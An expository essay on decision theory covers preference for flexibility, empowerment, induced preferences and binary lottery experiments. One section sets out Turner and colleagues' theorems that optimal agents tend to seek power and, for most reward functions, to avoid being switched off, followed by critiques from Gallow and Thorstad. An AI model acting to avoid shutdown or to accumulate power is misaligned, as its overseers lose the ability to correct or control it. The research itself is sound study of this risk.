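To show that the agent adds up her best utilities across tastes, rather than combining them in some other way, they needed the independence axiom to hold for menus as well as lotteries. Their argument for this axiom assumes that she doesn't mind whether she learns the result of a lottery before or after choosing from the menu. Ergin and Sarver (2015) drop this assumption in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space: A Corrigendum*, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) found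 that two of the 2001 theorems needed stronger axioms, but the result about adding up utilities still holds for agents who never prefer a smaller menu.

Even with lotteries, preferences over menus don't reveal how likely the agent thinks each taste is, because a rare but strong taste can affect the value of a menu as much as a frequent but weak one. Suppose a second diner expects to be in the mood for fish with probability 0.8, when fish is worth 2.5 to her and chicken 0.625. In her other mood, fish is worth 2.5 and chicken 10. Multiplying each utility by its probability gives 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 2, just as for the first diner, so the two diners value every menu equally.

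Dekel and colleagues suggest including on the menu something whose value doesn't depend on the agent's mood, such as money, as a common yardstick. Sadowski's *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) instead lets the choice between menus depend on objective states of the world.

The diner could list her moods, but people also save money for needs they can't name in advance. Dekel and colleagues wanted their theory to cover such cases. An agent who can't say what might happen may still choose between menus as if she had a definite list of ways she might later rank the options. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether she has such a list in mind.

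A larger menu can also be worse. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who plans to eat a healthy snack but might be tempted by something sweet or something salty, depending on her mood. She may prefer a menu of the healthy snack and either one of the others to a menu of all three, because all three would leave her tempted in either mood. Their more general theory therefore allows some tastes to count against a menu. The with-and-without rule assumes that an owner will follow her best plan, so it can't assign a negative worth to an object she is free to leave unused. But someone who expects to be tempted might pay a friend to take away her key to the wine cellar.

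### Measuring how much an agent can do

A robot also has a menu, made up of everything it could bring about from where it is. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to measure such menus, which they called empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their formula for an agent that takes *n* actions, $A_1$ to $A_n$, and then makes an observation, $O_n$:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, O_n)$$

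Here *I* is the mutual information, which is how many bits someone could learn about the agent's actions by seeing the observation that follows them. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. If actions have predictable effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about. An agent that can reach any of eight distinguishable rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and one that can reach either of two has 1 bit. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the measure combines an agent's influence on the world with its ability to perceive that influence, so two rooms that look the same to the agent count as one.

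One can calculate empowerment without knowing what the agent wants, but the result may include options the agent has no use for. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to reach it. A robot assistant can either clear the way to the goals or give her a board of seven switches that don't affect any of them.

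At each step, she can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing, so the board gives her 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the assistant clears the way instead, she can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches, although she could then achieve nothing she wants. Under Kreps's formula, the board would add no value, because an option adds value only if it is the best available under some taste.

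The AI researcher Alex Turner and his co-authors bring in goals by averaging over many of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an agent in a state *s* that might have any of a range of reward functions *R*, each of which assigns a reward to every state. For each reward function, they find the value of *s* if the agent follows its best policy, written $V^*_R(s)$. They then average over a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

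$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\bigr]$$

The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

For example, suppose the reward for being in each room is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others, and the agent can enter any room its keys open and stay there. If its keys open one room, its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. With two rooms, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, and with *n* rooms it is *n*/(*n* + 1). A second room adds about 0.17, but a tenth adds less than 0.01.

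POWER and Kreps's formula are both averages of a maximum. The futures the agent could reach from *s* make up its menu, and each reward function is a possible taste. We find the value of the best future under each reward function, then average those values. For the diner, with equal weight on her two moods, this again gives 2.5 for each single voucher and 4 for the open one.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a third measure, from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham, based on how likely the agent would be to achieve each possible goal if she tried. In its simplest form, for an agent who always picks the best action, it is the logarithm of Kreps's formula with a utility equal to the chance of achieving the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with a score that ranks states in the same order as this measure. Across 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, the average rank correlation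 was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This was a favourable test for empowerment, because every outcome was somebody's possible goal.

In Kreps's theorem, the agent is unsure of her own future tastes, and we infer those tastes from her choices. In Turner's framework, the agent knows its reward function, and whoever calculates POWER chooses the distribution over reward functions. A state's high POWER is therefore not in itself a reason for any particular agent to go there. For example, a diner who knows she will want fish values both the fish voucher and the open voucher at 4, so she has no reason to pay extra for the open one, though someone who doesn't know her mood would still score it higher.

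### Do most goals favour more options?

Turner and colleagues proved theorems about when agents tend to choose states with more options. Suppose a corridor forks. The left branch leads to one room and the right branch to two, and the agent will stay forever in whichever room it picks. The rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which room has which. In four of the six possible assignments, the best room is on the right, so an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will go right.

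The theorems generalise this example. They hold for "most" reward functions in the sense that we take any reward function, list all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states, and count how many favour each action. They assume that:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in;
- the agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function;
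- the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, as the two rooms on the right contain a copy of the single room on the left.

The theorem that covers the widest range of environments also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward, without discounting. Turner and colleagues apply it to artificial agents that people can switch off. If being switched off is a single state with no way out, and the agent could otherwise end up in many different states, then avoiding the switch is optimal for most reward functions. They also note that in some environments, seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because a few reward functions with large gains can raise the average, whereas "most" counts every reward function equally.

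The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad have questioned how much we can learn about real AI systems from such arguments. Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards choices that leave more choices open later, but he thought this only weakly supported predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad argued that theorems about power-seeking don't establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity.

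Counting reward functions is an obvious weak point of the argument. If whoever trains the agent always puts the highest reward in the room on the left, the agent will go left every time, even though four of the six possible assignments favour the right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments are likelier than others and that designers try to choose good ones, but reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That possibility is a reason to check what a given reward function encourages, but it doesn't show how often designers will get it wrong. Turner and colleagues also accept that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

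The theorems help explain why agents with very different ends often want the same means. Money is useful for most ends because the options it provides include something good for nearly all of them. But an agent with a particular end wants money only if the best of those options is better than what it could get without it.

### Gift cards with too many uses

The with-and-without rule values a gift card at its best use, so learning that the card also works in a worse shop should never lower its value. Spiller and Ariely tested this in two preregistered experiments with 2,205 people (*How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on...*, 2020).

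In the first study, 1,202 people said how much they would pay for $20 of Amazon credit. Some credits covered a single category of goods, such as camping gear or video games, and others could be spent on either of two categories. Participants also chose between the categories, which showed which one each preferred. On average, people offered $0.60 less for a credit that covered two categories than others offered for a credit that covered only their preferred category.

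The average offer was $11.03 for the better category alone and $7.46 for the worse one. The reduction of $0.60 is 17 per cent of that gap, as if people had taken an average with a weight of 0.83 on the better use and 0.17 on the worse. An averaging rule also implies that the reduction should grow as the two uses become more unequal, and it grew by about $0.18 to $0.24 for each extra dollar of difference between them.

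The experiment also varied whether people chose between the categories before or after making their offers. Those who chose afterwards offered $0.79 less for the broader credit. Those who chose first offered $0.64 more for it, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was significant, but a replication did not find a significant difference. Spiller and Ariely suspected that the groups compared in the replication were not equivalent.

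The second experiment used $25 gift cards and real money. Each of the 1,003 participants first rated a list of shops from 0 to 100 and then stated the most they would pay for each card. The researchers drew a price at random for each of ten winners, who bought the card at that price if their stated maximum was at least that high. Misstating this maximum could therefore only hurt the participant. On average, people offered $12.83 for a card that worked only at the shop they had rated higher and $12.07, or $0.76 less, for a card that also worked at the shop they had rated lower.

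The shops in each pair had the same owner and accepted each other's cards. Someone who bought a Walmart card could also use it at Sam's Club, whether or not she knew this. The two groups were therefore pricing the same cards, and those told about the second shop offered less.

These figures come from pairs of shops whose ratings differed by at least 10 points, as the researchers had planned. When the ratings were closer, people offered $0.63 more for the card that worked at both. Spiller and Ariely suggest that the value of flexibility may outweigh the effect of averaging when the two uses are almost equally good. Some of the increase may also come from mistakes about which shop a person preferred.

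The experiments also count against other explanations. The trouble of spending a card can't explain the reduction, since every card had to be spent. If a dislike of difficult choices caused it, the reduction should have been largest when the two uses were about equally good, but it was largest when they were most unequal.

A person who values a card less because it has an extra use violates preference for flexibility, so Kreps's formula can't represent her preferences with any list of future tastes. The more general theory of Dekel and colleagues could represent them by treating the worse shop as a temptation. But it would be strange to fear being tempted into Sam's Club, and it is hard to see why the temptation would disappear once people had stated which category they preferred. It seems more likely that most of them had not worked out how they would use the card. Once prompted to think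 about it, they valued the card roughly as they should according to the theory.

The economists Le Lec and Tarroux independently found a similar pattern with sets of options from which people would later choose. According to Spiller and Ariely, people were willing to pay less for a set when it included less attractive options, and the worse those options were, the less they would pay. In 2004, Miller and Shapira had found a comparable effect with financial options, which give the holder the right to buy an asset later at a fixed price. If the asset turns out to be worth less than that price, the holder doesn't buy, so it makes no difference whether it is worth $1 less or $1,000 less. People nevertheless paid less for an option when the possible shortfall was larger.

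Other evidence suggests that having several uses can make a means seem worse at each one. In *The Perceived Value of Money Depends on Irrelevant Uses* (2014), an earlier draft of their paper, Spiller and Ariely describe a study in which people were less likely to write with a pen after seeing a demonstration of its built-in laser pointer. The draft calls money the "ultimate multifinal resource", meaning it serves more ends than any other means. If the same effect applies to money, people may undervalue it compared with the best thing they could buy, and so spend it too readily on things they want less.

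That is still a guess, because neither of the 2020 experiments used ordinary money. A gift card for two shops has two clear kinds of use, and both experiments reminded people of them. Money can buy far more things, at very different prices, and Spiller and Ariely don't know whether people would average the value of one sandwich with that of a tiny fraction of a car.

### Valuing choice itself

The diner values her open voucher only because it will get her a better meal. But some people also seem to value having a choice for its own sake, so that it has final as well as instrumental value for them. Spiller and Ariely cite studies in which people preferred to have a choice even when it would not improve what they got, or disliked being offered only one option. In another study, people paid too much to keep options open.

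We might try to separate the two by adding an option that the agent would never pick. The diner prefers fish or chicken to the omelette in both of her moods, so adding the omelette to her open voucher has no instrumental value. If she still pays extra for it, she may simply like having more to choose from. But she may also have a third mood we don't know about, in which she would want the omelette.

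Kreps's axioms can't settle the matter, because someone who always prefers a longer menu satisfies both of them. We can therefore describe her as unsure of her tastes even if she just enjoys long menus. Lotteries provide a better test. Suppose the voucher already covers fish and chicken, and the restaurant offers to add "we toss a coin and bring you one or the other". If the diner's future tastes obey expected utility theory, she will always like at least one of the two dishes as much as the coin toss, so the offer is worth nothing to her as a means to a better meal. If she would pay for it anyway, we can't explain that by supposing she has another possible future taste that obeys the theory.

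Utility theory can still represent someone who enjoys choosing if we count the enjoyment as part of the outcome. "Eating fish after turning down chicken" and "eating fish because there was nothing else" can then have different utilities, just as keeping a red mug and swapping it for a blue one had different utilities for Emily. Spiller and Ariely's experiments don't show how much such enjoyment is worth, because even the most restricted cards let people choose from a whole shop or category of goods.

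## When preferences over means break the independence axiom

The open voucher is worth 4 to the diner only because she learns her mood before she orders. If the restaurant made her order a month ahead, she would have to settle on one dish for both moods, and the voucher would be worth only 2.5 to her, the same as a voucher for fish.

Economists call an agent's preferences over means *induced preferences* when they follow from her preferences over ends and the best use she could make of each means. If she has to start using a means before she knows exactly what she has, her induced preferences can violate the independence axiom even though her preferences over ends satisfy it.

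### Two keys and two doors

Suppose key 1 opens door 1 and key 2 opens door 2, and behind each door is a prize worth 10. The doors are at opposite ends of a long corridor. An agent has one of the keys in a sealed envelope. She has time to try only one door, and she can't open the envelope until she reaches it.

If she knows whether the envelope contains key 1 or key 2, she walks to the matching door and gets 10. But if someone tossed a coin to decide which key to put in, and she doesn't know the result, she has an even chance of choosing the wrong door, so the envelope is worth 5.

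These values break the independence axiom. The agent is indifferent between key 1 and key 2, so the axiom requires her to remain indifferent when we mix each of them half and half with key 2. But mixing key 1 with key 2 gives a coin toss between the keys, which is worth 5, while mixing key 2 with itself still gives key 2 for certain, which is worth 10.

Mixing can also reverse a strict preference. If the prize behind door 1 is worth 11, she prefers key 1 to key 2. After the same mixing, the lottery made from key 1 is worth 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, and the one made from key 2 is still worth 10.

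The agent maximises expected utility over prizes throughout, so an even chance of a prize worth 10 is worth 5 to her. But we can't represent her preferences over keys by giving each key a utility and taking averages, because if both keys have a utility of 10, every lottery between them also has an expected utility of 10.

Let *p* be the probability that the envelope contains key 1. Walking to door 1 is worth 10*p* and walking to door 2 is worth 10(1 − *p*), so the envelope is worth

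$$V(p) = \max\bigl(10p,\; 10(1-p)\bigr)$$

| Chance of key 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of walking to door 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Worth of walking to door 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Worth of the envelope | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

Each plan's expected utility is a linear function of *p*, because changing *p* only changes the weights in an average. The agent chooses whichever plan has the higher expected utility, so the graph of the agent's expected utility against *p* is V-shaped.

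The same thing happens with any number of plans and any number of means. Suppose we mix two lotteries, *p* and *q*, with weights λ and 1 − λ. The best plan for the mixture has a value equal to λ times its value under *p* plus 1 − λ times its value under *q*. But that plan can't do better under *p* than the best plan for *p*, or better under *q* than the best plan for *q*. Therefore

$$V(\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q) \;\le\; \lambda V(p) + (1-\lambda) V(q)$$

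which is the definition of a convex function. The two sides differ by what the agent loses through having to use one plan for both lotteries.

If she could look in the envelope before setting off, she would always walk to the right door, and the coin toss would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. She should therefore pay up to 5 for a look. When she already knows which key is inside, a look is worth nothing.

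*The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution of Uncertainty* (Chew and Epstein, 1989) splits the independence axiom into two conditions, which help show where the axiom fails. The first, consistency, requires that if a person will prefer one lottery to another tomorrow, she also prefers it today as one branch of a coin toss whose result she sees today. The second, indifference to timing, requires that she not care whether she sees the result of a toss today or tomorrow, as long as the chances are the same. Together with continuity, these conditions imply that she ranks tomorrow's lotteries by expected utility.

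The agent with the envelope is consistent, but she can't be indifferent to when she learns the result of the toss. The same toss is worth 10 to her if she sees the result before she sets off and 5 if she sees it at the door. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't represent this difference, because it leaves out the stages between her choice and the final outcome.

### Income and saving

Economists encountered this problem when studying money. Someone may have to decide how much to spend this year before she knows what she will earn next year. Her preferences over consumption can then obey expected utility theory while her preferences over income violate it. The usual references for this result are Mossin (1969), *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context*, and Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*.

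Suppose a woman has £13,000 in savings and an equal chance of getting a £32,000 bonus or nothing next year. There is no interest, and she can borrow against a bonus she is sure of. Her utility from a year's spending is the square root of the amount in thousands of pounds.

If she knows there will be no bonus, she does best to spend £6,500 in each year, which gives her √6.5 + √6.5 ≈ 5.10. If she knows she will get it, she spends £22,500 in each year, which gives her about 9.49. Her expected utility if she hears the news today is therefore 0.5 × 5.10 + 0.5 × 9.49 ≈ 7.29.

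If she doesn't hear until next year, her best plan is to spend £9,000 now, which leaves £4,000 if the bonus doesn't come and £36,000 if it does. This gives her √9 + 0.5 × √4 + 0.5 × √36 = 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. She loses 0.29 because £9,000 is too much to spend now if the bonus doesn't come and too little if it does.

A breach of independence requires a third possible bonus, because with only two she always prefers a better chance of the larger one, and expected utility theory can represent that. A certain bonus of £11,500 is also worth 7 to her, since she would then have £24,500 to divide equally between the years, so she is indifferent between it and the late toss for £32,000. If a second coin, which she also sees only next year, decides which of these two she gets, independence requires that the mixture be worth 7 as well. But even with her best plan, which is now to spend about £10,000 this year,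 the mixture is worth only about 6.98.

This violation is tiny compared with the one in the keys example. The saver can spend an amount in between, which is nearly right in every case, whereas the agent in the corridor gains nothing by stopping halfway between the doors. So how badly induced preferences break the axiom depends on how much the agent loses by preparing for the wrong thing.

Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, connected such cases to his generalised expected utility analysis. In that analysis, an agent can break independence overall but still rank small changes to any one lottery roughly as an expected utility maximiser would. The envelope example fits this pattern except at the point of the V. If the chance of key 1 is 0.8, the agent will go to door 1, and raising that chance by 0.01 raises the envelope's value to her by 0.1. If the chance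 is 0.2, she will go to door 2, and the same increase lowers the envelope's value by 0.1.

### When expected utility still fits

Induced preferences satisfy the independence axiom if the agent has nothing to decide until she knows what she has, or if one plan is best for all the lotteries she compares. For instance, door 1 is always a best choice for envelopes with at least an even chance of containing key 1, so each of these envelopes is worth 10*p* and the axiom holds for them.

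The axiom can survive even when her best plan changes. Suppose the owner of a chest has a key that will open it with probability *p*, and she must decide today whether to hire a van for tomorrow. The van costs her 2 units, but without it she can carry off only half of the jewels, which are worth 10 in all. Her prospects are worth

$$V(p) = \max(10p - 2,\; 5p)$$

She hires the van if *p* is above 0.4. The function bends at that point, but it always rises with *p*, so she ranks all keys by their chance of working, as expected utility theory requires. She also prefers to learn early whether a key works. If *p* is 0.5, hiring the van is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If she could test the key first, she would hire the van only if the key worked, which is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.

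Kreps and the American economist Evan Porteus built a theory that fits this owner. In two papers, published in 1978 and 1979, they let an agent distinguish between lotteries by when she learns the result. If we leave out what she consumes in the meantime, the value of a lottery over results *x* that she learns late is

$$V = \Phi\bigl(\mathbb{E}[u(x)]\bigr)$$

where Φ is an increasing function. If she learns the result early, we apply Φ to each possible *u(x)* separately and then take the average. A convex Φ gives a liking for early news, a concave one gives a liking for late news, and a straight line gives ordinary expected utility. For the owner of the chest, *u* is 1 if the key works and 0 if it doesn't, and Φ is the function with the bend in it. Kreps and Porteus called such preferences "temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern".

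Kreps and Porteus's theory can't represent the agent in the corridor. The two keys are equally good for her, so they must have the same *u*. A late coin toss between them has the same expected *u*, so Φ gives it the same value as either key, 10. Kreps and Porteus recognised this limit. Their theory allows for the benefit of hearing sooner, but the independence axiom can still fail among lotteries whose results the agent learns on the same day.

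Ergin and Sarver distinguish the two cases by how the agent's action in the meantime can affect her preferences. In Kreps and Porteus's theory, her action may change how much she cares about the result, but it never changes which lotteries are better. With or without a van, the owner hopes that the key works. Machina's theory drops this restriction. The corridor example requires this, because the agent hopes for key 1 if she is on her way to door 1 and key 2 if she is on her way to door 2.

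The same test works for savers. The woman with the square-root utility becomes more cautious about next year's bonus the more she spends this year. Suppose instead that the utility of spending *x* is −e^(−x). Spending more this year then multiplies all of next year's utilities by the same factor, which leaves her ranking of bonuses alone. If she has savings of *w*, may borrow freely and learns her bonus *y* late, the best she can do is

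$$V = -2\sqrt{e^{-w}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-y}\bigr]}$$

This is an increasing function of the expected value of −e^(−y), so she ranks bonuses by expected utility, although she still wants to hear early. But this utility function is peculiar in that people with it accept the same gambles however rich they are.

### Early news with nothing to decide

People sometimes want news they have no apparent use for. Chew and Epstein describe a doctoral student who is about to leave for a prepaid month's holiday in France. The examiners have marked his exams, and he can learn the result before he goes or when he gets back. Some students would want to know before leaving and others would not, and it is hard to call either group irrational.

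Suppose he has finished his degree and likes two universities equally. One of them has made him an offer, but he doesn't know which. Chew and Epstein expect more people to be indifferent about when they find out, since neither answer is better. They show that if timing never matters in such cases, and their other conditions hold, a mixture of equally good lotteries must be as good as either one. This condition is weaker than independence, and it is reasonable for a student who has nothing to prepare. The agent in the corridor violates even this condition, because she would pay 5 to know which of two equally good keys she has. The student would be in her position if he had to rent a flat near one of the universities before he left.

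An economist who saw only the student's choices about when to hear might not know about the flat. Ergin and Sarver prove that, under their axioms, we can always represent a liking for early news as if there were something like the flat, a *hidden action* that the agent takes between the early news and the late news. One of the axioms is that she never dislikes early news. For a lottery *P* over menus *A*, and with finitely many possible tastes, the representation is

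$$V(P) = \sum_{A} P(A)\; \max_{\theta}\Bigl[\,\sum_{\omega} \pi_{\theta}(\omega)\, \max_{b \in A} U_{\theta}(b,\omega) \;-\; c(\theta)\Bigr]$$

The agent first learns which menu she has. She then takes a hidden action θ at a cost of *c*(θ), which may affect both her utilities and the probabilities of her future tastes ω. Finally, she learns her taste and picks the best option *b* from the menu. If she has only one hidden action and its cost is zero, the model becomes Kreps's way of valuing a menu, averaged over the menus she might get.

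In one of their examples, a pupil prefers school *b* but may have to go to school *a*, and her family must buy a house near one of the schools. Suppose school *b* is worth 10 with a house nearby and 7 with a house near *a*, while school *a* is worth 5 with a house nearby and 1 with a house near *b*. She has a one-half chance of being able to choose *b*. If the family must buy before it finds out whether she can, the best plan is to buy near *a*, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6. If it finds out first, it can buy near the school she will attend, and the expected value rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

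The hidden action may also be mental. Another pupil has already settled where to live but doesn't know which school would suit her. The right one is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, and the effort of finding out which is which reduces her utility by 0.3. If she learns first that she has a choice, she makes the effort and gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If she learns first that she has none, she doesn't make the effort and gets 0.5, so her average is 0.6. If she must submit her ranking without knowing whether it will count, making the effort would give her 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.45, so she doesn't make it and gets 0.5.

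Both pupils like early news, but they need different things from the school system. Holding the whole procedure a month earlier could help the family that is buying a house, but it would not help the second pupil, who needs to know whether she has a choice before she starts comparing schools.

So a wish for knowledge that looks final may be instrumental, but the theorem shows only that we can describe it that way. A student who can't enjoy France without knowing the result also satisfies the axioms. We can count his "mental preparation" as a hidden action, but nothing in his choices shows that he performs one.

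An ordinary planner has reason to want news about income early. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) stress that the same isn't true of news about consumption, because by then the plans are already fixed. Yet economists have often built a liking for early news about consumption into their models, partly as a side effect of separating a person's dislike of risk from her dislike of uneven spending from year to year. In the standard model of expected utility over time, one curve determines both, so the model can't represent someone who hates gambling but doesn't mind a lean year followed by a rich one.

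Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, list three properties economists would like a model to have: the agent sticks to her plans, her attitude to time is separate from her attitude to risk, and she can be indifferent about when she learns what she will consume. No standard model has all three in general.

| | Sticks to her plans | Separates time from risk | Indifferent to timing of news about consumption |
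|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility over time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kreps and Porteus | Yes | Not fully | Only if it reduces to expected utility |
| Selden and Stux | Not in general | Yes | Yes |

The third model, from 1978, replaces each future year's risky consumption with the certain amount that the agent would find equally good, then adds up the utility from each year. Kubler and colleagues show that, with common forms of the utility functions, an investor who follows this model sticks to her plans if and only if the risk-adjusted return on her best portfolio is the same whatever has happened to her investments so far. The simplest case is an asset whose returns have the same distribution regardless of the past.

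When that condition fails, she will want to revise her plans, but the loss in welfare may be modest. Kubler and colleagues estimate that, for an investor with high risk aversion, the loss is very small if she is reluctant to shift spending between years, about 1 per cent if she is somewhat more willing, and about 4 per cent if she is very willing. By comparison, they cite a calculation that people in one well-known model of the Kreps–Porteus type would give up about 30 per cent of their lifetime consumption to learn everything early, with no practical benefit. In an experiment that Meissner and Pfeiffer published in 2022, roughly 40 per cent of participants were indifferent to timing, and those whom the theory predicted would pay most for early news tended to pay less.

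None of this restores the independence axiom for income, because a person can be indifferent about when she learns what she will eat next year and still need to know early what she will earn.

### Describing the outcome more fully

We can make the agent in the corridor obey the axiom by changing what we count as an outcome. "Having key 1" leaves out the door she has walked to. If we include it, there are four outcomes, and each has a fixed utility:

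| | Walked to door 1 | Walked to door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has key 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Has key 2 | 0 | 10 |

Walking to door 1 with an unknown key then gives her an even chance of utility 10 or 0, so its expected utility is 5. She ranks all lotteries over these four outcomes by expected utility, so her preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

Anyone can see which door the agent is standing at, and the door affects what she gets, so this redescription couldn't be used to excuse every possible choice, as the one with Emily and the mugs could. But we set out to find a utility for keys, and we now have utilities for combinations of a key and a door. The theorem also requires her to rank lotteries that she couldn't be offered in this situation, such as an even chance of "key 1 at door 1" and "key 2 at door 2". That lottery is worth 10, but she could have it only if someone told her which door to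 walk to.

The descriptions also grow quickly. Ten keys and ten doors give 100 combinations, and if each prize can be used in ten ways, there are 1,000. It is also not obvious where to stop, because the prize may itself be a means. Jewels that the agent intends to sell are worth whatever the buyer will pay, and she may have to travel to a buyer before she knows which buyer wants them.

The American statistician Leonard Savage discussed this difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), using the example of a man choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. How much the man will enjoy the convertible depends on, among other things, whether he gets the long holiday in a warm place that he is hoping for. Savage called the problem a *small world* when it is simplified to treat the three options as definite results. Its consequences, such as owning the convertible,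 are really acts in a larger world, with results that depend on facts the man doesn't know yet.

A small world causes no problems if each of its consequences corresponds to the same act in the larger world wherever it appears. "Having key 1" doesn't meet this condition. It amounts to standing at door 1 with the right key when the agent is sure of having key 1, but in the coin toss it may amount to standing at door 2 with the wrong key. The independence axiom requires "having key 1" to be the same consequence in both lotteries.

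Savage thought that, in principle, a person should make one decision about how to live her whole life and plan every later choice in advance. He also thought this was absurd as practical advice, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People have to work with small worlds, and he had no general test for whether a particular one was good enough. For means, the corridor example suggests a partial test. We can ask whether the agent will have to do anything about the lottery before she learns its result, and whether her best action depends on what she is likely to get.

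### Tokens that are chances of a prize

Some means pass that test easily. Suppose an experimenter pays people in tokens, each of which adds one percentage point to their chance of winning a fixed prize of €5. There is nothing to decide between getting the tokens and finding out about the prize. Someone with *n* tokens has an expected utility of

$$\frac{n}{100}\,u(5) + \Bigl(1 - \frac{n}{100}\Bigr)u(0) \;=\; u(0) + \frac{n}{100}\bigl[u(5) - u(0)\bigr]$$

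This is a straight line in *n*, however she feels about risks with money, so she should be neutral to risk in tokens and always choose the gamble that gives her more tokens on average. This holds even if she doesn't satisfy all of expected utility theory, as long as she prefers a better chance of the prize and treats a two-stage lottery like a single lottery with the same overall chances.

Economists call this the binary lottery procedure. The statistician Cedric Smith proposed it in 1961, and Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf first used it in 1979. It became popular because many experiments are easier to interpret if participants are risk neutral. *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, 1995) compared a group paid in tickets of this kind with a group paid directly in money. The ticket group departed further from risk neutrality. The gap grew when participants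 had easy access to each gamble's average payoff, although this should have helped them. After the journal version came out in 1999, experimenters largely gave up the procedure.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) tested the procedure again in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, using the simplest design they could devise. Their participants were generally averse to risk when they chose between gambles for money, and paying them in chances of a prize moved them significantly towards risk neutrality. The researchers also objected that many earlier tests had been part of auction experiments. Judging the procedure from people's bids requires assuming that they bid as a theory of strategy predicts, so an apparent failure might only show that the theory is wrong. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment by Selten and colleagues, who asked people to choose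 between lotteries and put a value on them.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, asked 126 students to estimate the percentage of red balls in a spinning cage, and paid them either in money or in points towards a prize. Estimates under the two schemes differed by only about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Theory predicted no noticeable difference in this task, so the result supports the procedure, but only weakly, because people who treated the points exactly like money would have produced the same result.

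Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, ran a more direct test with 119 people. In one task, participants chose one of four gambles, and a coin toss decided which of two numbers of tokens they got:

| Gamble | Overall chance of winning €5 | Tokens for heads | Tokens for tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 38% | 38 | 38 |
| Gamble 2 | 40% | 52 | 28 |
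| Gamble 3 | 44% | 72 | 16 |
| Gamble 4 | 42% | 84 | 0 |

Gamble 3 gives the best chance of winning the only prize. Only 34 per cent of participants chose it, while 58 per cent chose Gamble 1 or 2, in which the number of tokens varies less. In the other task, participants made ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, with the odds shifting steadily in favour of the riskier one. Someone who wanted the best chance of the prize would have switched to the riskier gamble after the fourth choice, and 17 per cent did. Of the 110 people who completed both tasks without switching back and forth, 11 made the choices that gave them the best chance of the prize in both.

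Participants who had played for money in earlier studies at the same laboratory behaved in much the same way. In the ten-choice task, Oechssler and Sofianos could not distinguish the pattern of switching from that of 947 people paid in money. The procedure seemed to make things neither worse nor better, so they disagree with both sides. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021) later published a journal article under nearly the same title, *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*.

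The stakes were small. Choosing gamble 2 instead of gamble 3 lowers the chance of winning €5 by 4 percentage points, a loss of 20 cents on average. Since participants were paid for only one of the two tasks, the expected cost was 10 cents. Some people may have made mistakes because they weren't interested. But carelessness alone wouldn't explain why so many more people erred towards the safe gambles than towards the risky one.

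A more likely explanation is that people treated the tokens like money. Someone who is used to preferring a safe £38 to a gamble on £72 or £16 may do the same with tokens, without working out what the tokens are for. This differs from the failure in the corridor, where the agent with the envelope breaks the independence axiom over keys because she has correctly worked out their best use. People who play safe with tokens have probably not done that reasoning.

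Oechssler and Sofianos mention another method that appears to do better. If participants know they will receive the average result of many draws from the gamble they choose, most behave as if they were risk neutral. Averaging removes nearly all of the risk, so participants don't need to reason from the tokens to the prize.

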